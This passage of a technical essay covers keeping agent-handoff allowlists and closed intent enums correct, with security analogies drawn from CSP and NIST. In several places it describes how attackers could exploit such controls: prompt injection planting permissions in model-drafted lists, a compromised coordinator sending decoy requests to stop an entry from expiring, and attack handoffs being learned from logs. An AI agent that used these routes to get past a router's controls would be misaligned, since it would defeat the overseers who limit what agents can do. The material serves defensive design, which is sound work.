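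Closed lists suit repetitive work with clear limits. Paying invoices, resetting passwords and booking standard travel involve the same few steps each time, and a company can write most of them down in advance. The exceptions are rare enough for people to handle, and most resemble earlier ones.

Open-ended research has no such fixed steps. An agent studying why a drug failed may need another agent to reanalyze some data, then look for a particular kind of side effect, then explain a contradiction between two papers. A list could contain `analyze_data` and `search_papers`, but most of the important details would be in the free text sent with them. If a list covered only 60% of 1,000 daily handoffs, people would have to handle the other 400. That would take almost 27 hours of work a day at four minutes each, and research questions would probably take longer than four minutes.

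New collaborations have a similar problem. When a company connects its agents to a partner's, neither side yet knows what the other will ask for. Part of this problem is easy to fix. In Rodrigues and Vas's experiment, a language model that received the new app's list of intents classified 93.9% of the app's requests correctly without retraining. But the model relied on a list that someone had already written. Until the partners have worked together for a while, a person may need to review most of their requests.

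To find out whether its work is regular enough for a list, a company can write one from a single month's handoffs and count how many of the next month's handoffs it covers. If coverage stays around 97%, the leftover work is manageable. If new kinds of request keep appearing at the same rate, a longer list won't solve the problem.

Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A group of research agents can exchange free text among themselves if none of them can spend money, change records or contact outsiders. When the research leads to a purchase, they can send the purchasing agent a closed intent such as `order_item`, with a catalog number and a quantity. The limits then apply where a manipulated request could do the most damage.

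## What does it take to keep the lists correct?

A developer can add an agent to Anthropic's financial-services repository, follow every documented step and pass the automatic check, and the agent may still be unable to receive handoffs. The README, Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), lists the steps as adding a plugin folder, adding a matching deployment folder and running `check.py`. It doesn't mention `ALLOWED_TARGETS`, the list `orchestrate.py` checks before delivering a handoff. According to *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions*, developers maintain that list by hand, separately from the plugin registry, and `check.py` doesn't compare the two.

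The official list may already be missing an agent. The copy in the Thai guide *orchestrate.py* has nine names and omits `meeting-prep-agent`, which the README and Anthropic's announcement both include among the ten agents. The copy is probably complete, because it fills five lines and both descriptions place the list on lines 23 to 27 of the official file. However, a tenth name could fit on those lines, so the official list may differ.

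Anthropic seems more likely to have left the meeting agent out by mistake than on purpose, though the printed list has no comment explaining the omission. A list should omit agents that never receive handoffs, but that rule would have removed most of the other names too. The table of agents in *Architecture* mentions incoming work for only one of them, the month-end closer. Reading untrusted material doesn't explain the omission either, because the earnings reviewer and the customer screener also read it.

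This is a small case of drift, the growing difference between a list and the system it is meant to describe. A missing name is easier to notice than an entry that is no longer needed, because the missing name blocks work.

Drift can also affect a project that takes precautions. *Task Types Reference*, which documents a closed set of task types, says that "if it diverges, the code wins", and the project queues an automatic repair of its documentation once 25 files have changed. Yet the page has 27 task types in a list and 28 in the table below it, because someone added `test-intelligence` only to the table. Only the documentation is wrong here, but a security reviewer who relied on the shorter list would miss a permitted task.

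### How the work grows

The number of possible pairs of sender and target, 30 for the office's six agents, grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Intents multiply it:

| Agents | Possible pairs | Combinations if each agent accepts four intents | New pairs when one more agent joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 120 | 12 |
| 20 | 380 | 1,520 | 40 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 9,800 | 100 |

When the router refuses everything else by default, developers only have to list the permitted pairs of agent and target. If each agent has a few targets, the list grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Fifty agents with three targets each need 150 pairs.

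It is harder to judge the combined effect of those 150 pairs. Suppose a company has two groups of 25 agents, and every agent can reach the others in its own group. One new handoff from the first group to the second lets every agent in the first reach every agent in the second, which adds 625 pairs to the reachable sets. A program can find the new pairs instantly, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable.

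The simplest way to limit this work is to have fewer agents. OpenAI advises developers to split off a specialist only when the next step needs different instructions, tools or policy. Going from 50 agents to 20 removes 84% of the possible pairs of agents. But a merged agent has the tools of all the agents it replaces, so it would be a bad idea to shorten the list by merging the invoice office's reader with its payments agent.

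### Adding an intent while the system runs

Changing an enum is risky when the sender and the receiver get the new version at different times. Suppose the office's payment program accepts two intents, `queue_payment` and `hold_payment`, and a developer adds `cancel_payment`. The coordinator gets the update on Monday and the payment program on Wednesday. If the coordinator sends `cancel_payment` on Tuesday, the payment program receives an intent that isn't in its enum.

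When a program receives an enum value it doesn't recognize, the result depends on the message format. Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging structured data between programs, sends each enum value as a number. Its documentation page *Enum Behavior* describes two ways of handling an unknown number. With an open enum, the receiving program gets the number and has to handle it. With a closed enum, Protocol Buffers stores the number with other unknown data and reports the field as unset. A program that reads the field anyway gets the default value.

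In the older version of the format, which uses closed enums, the default is the first value on the list unless the developer chooses another. If that value is `queue_payment`, a carelessly written payment program would respond to the coordinator's cancellation request by paying the invoice. Developers usually prevent this by putting a value such as `unspecified` first and refusing any request that contains it.

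In Protocol Buffers, "closed" describes where the format puts an unknown value. Unlike in a closed intent enum, it doesn't guarantee that anything refuses the request. A developer can build a closed intent enum on either an open or a closed Protocol Buffers enum, as long as the router refuses every value that has no rule. The open type makes logging easier because the unknown number stays in its field.

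Closed enums can also change the order of a list. If a program reads a list of enum values and forwards it, any values missing from its version of the enum move behind the rest. An instruction to cancel one payment and then queue its replacement could therefore arrive in reverse order. The office avoids this by putting only one intent in each handoff.

To add an intent safely, the developer updates the receiver first, then the router's rules, and finally the sender. To remove one, the developer works in the opposite order, so that no agent sends a request that its receiver no longer supports. An agent in a session that started before the removal may still have the old list of intents in its instructions, and Anthropic advertises sessions that can continue throughout a multi-hour deal closing. The receiver should therefore support a withdrawn intent until the last old session ends.

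Changing what an intent does while keeping its name is dangerous because every check still passes. If `queue_payment` once queued a payment for approval and a new version sends it immediately, the router can't detect the difference. An intent whose behavior changes should get a new name, and the old name shouldn't be reused.

### What happened to older allowlists

No one seems to have published measurements of drift in agents' lists. Older allowlists, such as those that websites send to browsers, offer evidence by analogy.

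A Content Security Policy tells a browser where a web page may load scripts and other resources from. It is meant to stop code that an attacker inserts into the page from running. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined 26,011 different policies from about 1.7 million hosts and found that an attacker could bypass 94.7% of them. Many policies allowed scripts written directly into the page, which defeats most of the protection.

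The lists themselves were also weak. Of the 15 domains that policies most often permitted as sources of scripts, 14 hosted a file an attacker could use to run other code. The browser would load the file because it came from a permitted domain, and the file would then let the attacker's code run. Problems of this kind made the script lists in 75.8% of the policies ineffective.

A website's developers could write a sensible list of domains and still be exposed to risk from anything those domains hosted. Agents have the same problem. If a developer gives the office's mail agent a tool for attaching company files, every agent that can reach the mail agent gains a possible route for sending those files out. The target allowlist hasn't changed, but its entries for the mail agent now permit more. The office should therefore review the entries for an agent whenever that agent's tools or instructions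 change.

The analogy is limited because the permitted domains often belonged to other companies and hosted many files, whereas the office controls all six of its agents. The study also counted policies that an attacker could bypass, not successful attacks, so its 94.7% figure can't be used to estimate how many agent systems have bad lists. But the study shows that thousands of organizations can deploy an allowlist and get little protection from it.

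Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that websites rely less on lists of domains and instead mark each script they put on a page with a random value that changes with each page load. The browser runs only scripts with that value. For agents, the closest equivalent is a permission issued for one job, such as a signed approval to pay one invoice.

Companies also use allowlists to control which programs can run on their computers. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (SP 800-167; Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) compares ways to identify a permitted program. A list can identify a program by its location, but then anyone who can replace the file there can run something else. It can instead use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. This is much stricter because changing the file changes the hash, but every software update requires a new entry.

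If a target allowlist identifies an agent only by the name `payments`, the router will keep delivering handoffs to whatever agent has that name, even if its instructions and tools have changed. The list of workers for each main agent in Anthropic's finance templates works similarly. *managed agent cookbooks*, a guide to deploying the templates, shows that the deployment script requests the "latest" version of each worker, so a changed worker takes effect without a change to the list.

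The office could store a hash of the payments agent's instructions and tools, and have the router refuse handoffs to that agent after any change until someone has reviewed it. This would be tedious for agents whose prompts change every week, but it seems reasonable for the one agent that can move money.

The NIST guide also warns that an organization will need dedicated staff to maintain its list, much as it would for antivirus software. It recommends first assessing whether the security benefit outweighs the disruption. An office with seven permitted combinations won't need a full-time employee for this, but someone must be responsible for the list.

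### Generating the list and the system from one source

The most direct way to prevent drift is to keep only one list. Microsoft's framework creates a handoff tool for each link the developer declares, so an agent has no tool for an undeclared link. OpenAI's toolkit similarly puts an agent's permitted handoffs in the code that creates the agent. *Multiagent* (Nowicki, 2026) gives an example for Claude Managed Agents in which a coordinator's own configuration names the three specialists that help it write sales proposals.

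A single source can still contain mistakes, which then spread everywhere it is used. If Anthropic generated `ALLOWED_TARGETS` from the names of all deployed agents, the list would automatically include the meeting agent and any new agent, however powerful. The list would stay up to date, but it would no longer record a decision about which agents to allow. The program should therefore take only the names from the deployment, and a person should write the permissions.

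Those permissions belong in the receiving agent's definition, where its owner can decide which senders to accept. Anyone who can edit the definition can also change the permissions, so a second person should approve each edit.

Fallback lists can become outdated. *handoff inventory*, a documentation page for a voice application, describes a map of handoffs that the software builds from the agents' definitions. For compatibility, one component still uses a fixed map if it doesn't receive the generated one. If developers forget to update the fixed map, a configuration error could restore old permissions. Where agents handle money, the router should refuse every handoff when it can't load the current list.

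### Checking the list before each release

Anthropic's developers already prevent one kind of drift. Their agents use "skills", files of written instructions for particular jobs, and each agent has its own copies. `check.py` compares every copy with the original and reports an error if they differ. According to CodeDocs Vault's *Key Files*, the script is 167 lines long. A comparable test for the target allowlist would add only a few:

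```
deployed = the names of the agents' deployment folders
excluded = agents left out on purpose, each with a written reason

fail if an agent in deployed is in neither ALLOWED_TARGETS nor excluded
fail if a name in ALLOWED_TARGETS or excluded is not in deployed
fail if a name is in both ALLOWED_TARGETS and excluded
```

The list of exclusions would have settled the question about the meeting agent. The test should use the deployment folders because only ten of the 20 plugins in the plugin registry are agents, and a simple comparison with the registry would wrongly report the other ten as errors.

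A test shouldn't always require two lists to match. In the project behind *Task Types Reference*, the internal task list is deliberately longer than the list available to outside requests, because only the system can use tasks such as `startup`. The test there should check that every public task is also on the internal list.

For the invoice office, the test could also confirm that each intent has a template and a receiver that supports it, and print any agents newly added to a reachable set. But a build-time check covers only the repository, and the operator's table of addresses for `orchestrate.py` may still map a correct name to an outdated agent. The router should therefore repeat the comparison when it starts.

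These tests mainly check consistency. If the reader and payments agents both exist, an unnecessary permission for the reader to contact the payments agent would pass every test.

### Removing entries that nobody uses

A company can use the router's log to find and remove permitted combinations that an agent hasn't used for, say, 90 days. The log is complete only if every handoff goes through the router. *managed agent cookbooks* describes this setup, where the named agents never call each other directly.

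Expiry works badly for requests that are rare but important. Suppose the office needs `propose_change` twice a year on average, at random times. The chance of a 90-day period without a single use is

*e*<sup>−2 × 90/365</sup> ≈ 61%.

The rule would probably remove the intent before the office needed it again. An emergency request such as `hold_payment` might go unused for years and still be worth keeping. Expiry should therefore trigger a review by the receiving agent's owner, who can renew an entry and record why it is needed.

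An attacker can also stop an entry from expiring by using it. If every handoff logged as delivered counts as use, a compromised coordinator could keep the permission by sending a harmless-looking request every few weeks. Counting only requests that led to a completed and checked job would make this harder.

### Logging before refusing

A new list will usually contain mistakes, so it makes sense to have the router record its decisions for a while before enforcing them. The NIST guide recommends this for programs on a company's computers, and MAS-Guard's shadow mode does it for agents. The office could run its list this way for a month, review the handoffs the router would have refused, and add the legitimate ones.

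Rare kinds of requests may not appear even in a month of heavy use. At 1,000 handoffs a day, the office would log 30,000 in a month. If a certain kind of request never appeared among them, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3 in 30,000, or one every ten days, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, so it is too optimistic for work that happens only at the end of a quarter or a year.

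The list doesn't protect the office during the trial, and the trial may never end, because each newly discovered exception is a reason to wait another month and nobody sees the attacks that enforcement would have stopped. A company can instead enforce the most important rules immediately. The invoice office has no legitimate reason to let the reader contact the payments agent, so the router can refuse that handoff from the first day and only log less dangerous ones.

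### Letting software write the first draft

Software can propose a list by examining the system's code, its past handoffs or descriptions of its agents. All three methods save typing, but the list still needs review.

Code is the best source when ordinary programs decide where work goes, because it contains the permitted targets. When a language model chooses the target, the code shows only which choices the model has. A generator would then copy an overly broad setup, such as the Python default in Microsoft's framework, into the list. It may also include routes from unused code. The developers of the voice application in *handoff inventory* found about 600 lines of handoff code that the application had never used.

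Past handoffs show what the agents did, including anything they shouldn't have done. Suppose an attacker used a compromised ledger checker to contact the mail agent during the month the office uses to build its list. The new list would permit that handoff indefinitely, and the next attack that used it would look like ordinary work. The NIST guide's solution to a similar problem on computers is to build the first list from a machine known to be clean. An agent system has no obvious equivalent to a clean machine, but the office could build its list only from jobs that an employee has checked from the original email to the final payment.

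Requiring a minimum number of uses doesn't solve this. A combination that appears three times in 30,000 handoffs may be an attack or the correct response to an unusual invoice. A threshold of ten would exclude both, and a patient attacker could exceed it.

A language model can read descriptions of the agents and propose permissions before the system has run. Several defenses discussed earlier use models this way, including ControlValve, MAS-Guard's charters and SEAgent's labels. A model may infer that a refund agent needs access to order records, even in a new system with no past handoffs to count. But it may grant whatever sounds useful. Prompt injection can also corrupt its proposals if its input includes past messages or descriptions written by outsiders. That would be worse than a single bad handoff because the injected permission would stay on the list.

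The model should therefore see only material that the company controls, and its proposal should have no effect until a person approves it. Reviewing is easier if reviewers see only what changed since the last version and how each change affects the reachable sets. Nobody is likely to read 150 unchanged pairs carefully every week, but a reviewer can assess a new permission from the ledger checker to mail in a minute if it appears with the warning "the reader can now reach mail".

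### Agents that belong to different organizations

All these methods assume that one organization can inspect every agent and change every list. That stops being true when the office's suppliers send invoices through their own agents.

In August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organization. The report distinguishes three situations by how much common governance the agents have. In "singular governance", one organization controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. In "federated governance", several organizations follow agreed rules in a shared environment, such as a marketplace. In "open environments", agents meet over public infrastructure without a central authority. The report's central point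 is that with each step away from singular governance, more of the controls are outside the reach of the organization that deployed the agent. This applies directly to lists, although the report offers a framework for analysis and doesn't test any.

The office could still decide which outside agents may contact its own. It couldn't compute their reachable sets, because it doesn't know which other agents can influence a supplier's agent. It would also have trouble keeping the names up to date. If 200 suppliers have three agents each, the office depends on 600 agents that other companies can replace without notice. One change per supplier per year would mean almost four changes a week.

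Listing the suppliers instead of their agents would be more practical. Each supplier would sign its agents' requests with its own key and decide which agents could use it. The office's router would accept invoices signed by any listed supplier and tie each invoice to the company that signed it. This would reduce the list from 600 entries to 200, but an attacker who compromised any agent with access to a supplier's key could submit invoices in that supplier's name. The office should therefore treat the contents of invoices as outside data, as it does with email.

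A shared set of intents is also harder to change. The office can update its own receiver before its senders, but it can't make 200 companies install an update in the same week. It would have to support both the old and new versions for months, and someone would have to decide when to drop the old one. In a marketplace, the operator could decide that, if the members had agreed to accept its decision.

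The members may not want the same intents, either. Reid and colleagues identify misaligned incentives as a source of new failures under federated governance. Suppliers benefit from an intent for submitting invoices easily, while buyers also want one for disputing them. If the marketplace's list has only the first, the buyers' agents have the same problem the office's reader had with the withdrawn invoice, and no single buyer can add the missing intent.

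In an open environment, the office can't list agents it has never heard of. Reid and colleagues distinguish two settings in such environments, one where an agent's operating scope is locked down and one where general-purpose agents take part in shared governance. For the office, locking down the scope could mean refusing all strangers' agents, or accepting one kind of request from anyone and passing it to the reader. A stranger's agent would then have no more access than a person who emails the office an invoice today.
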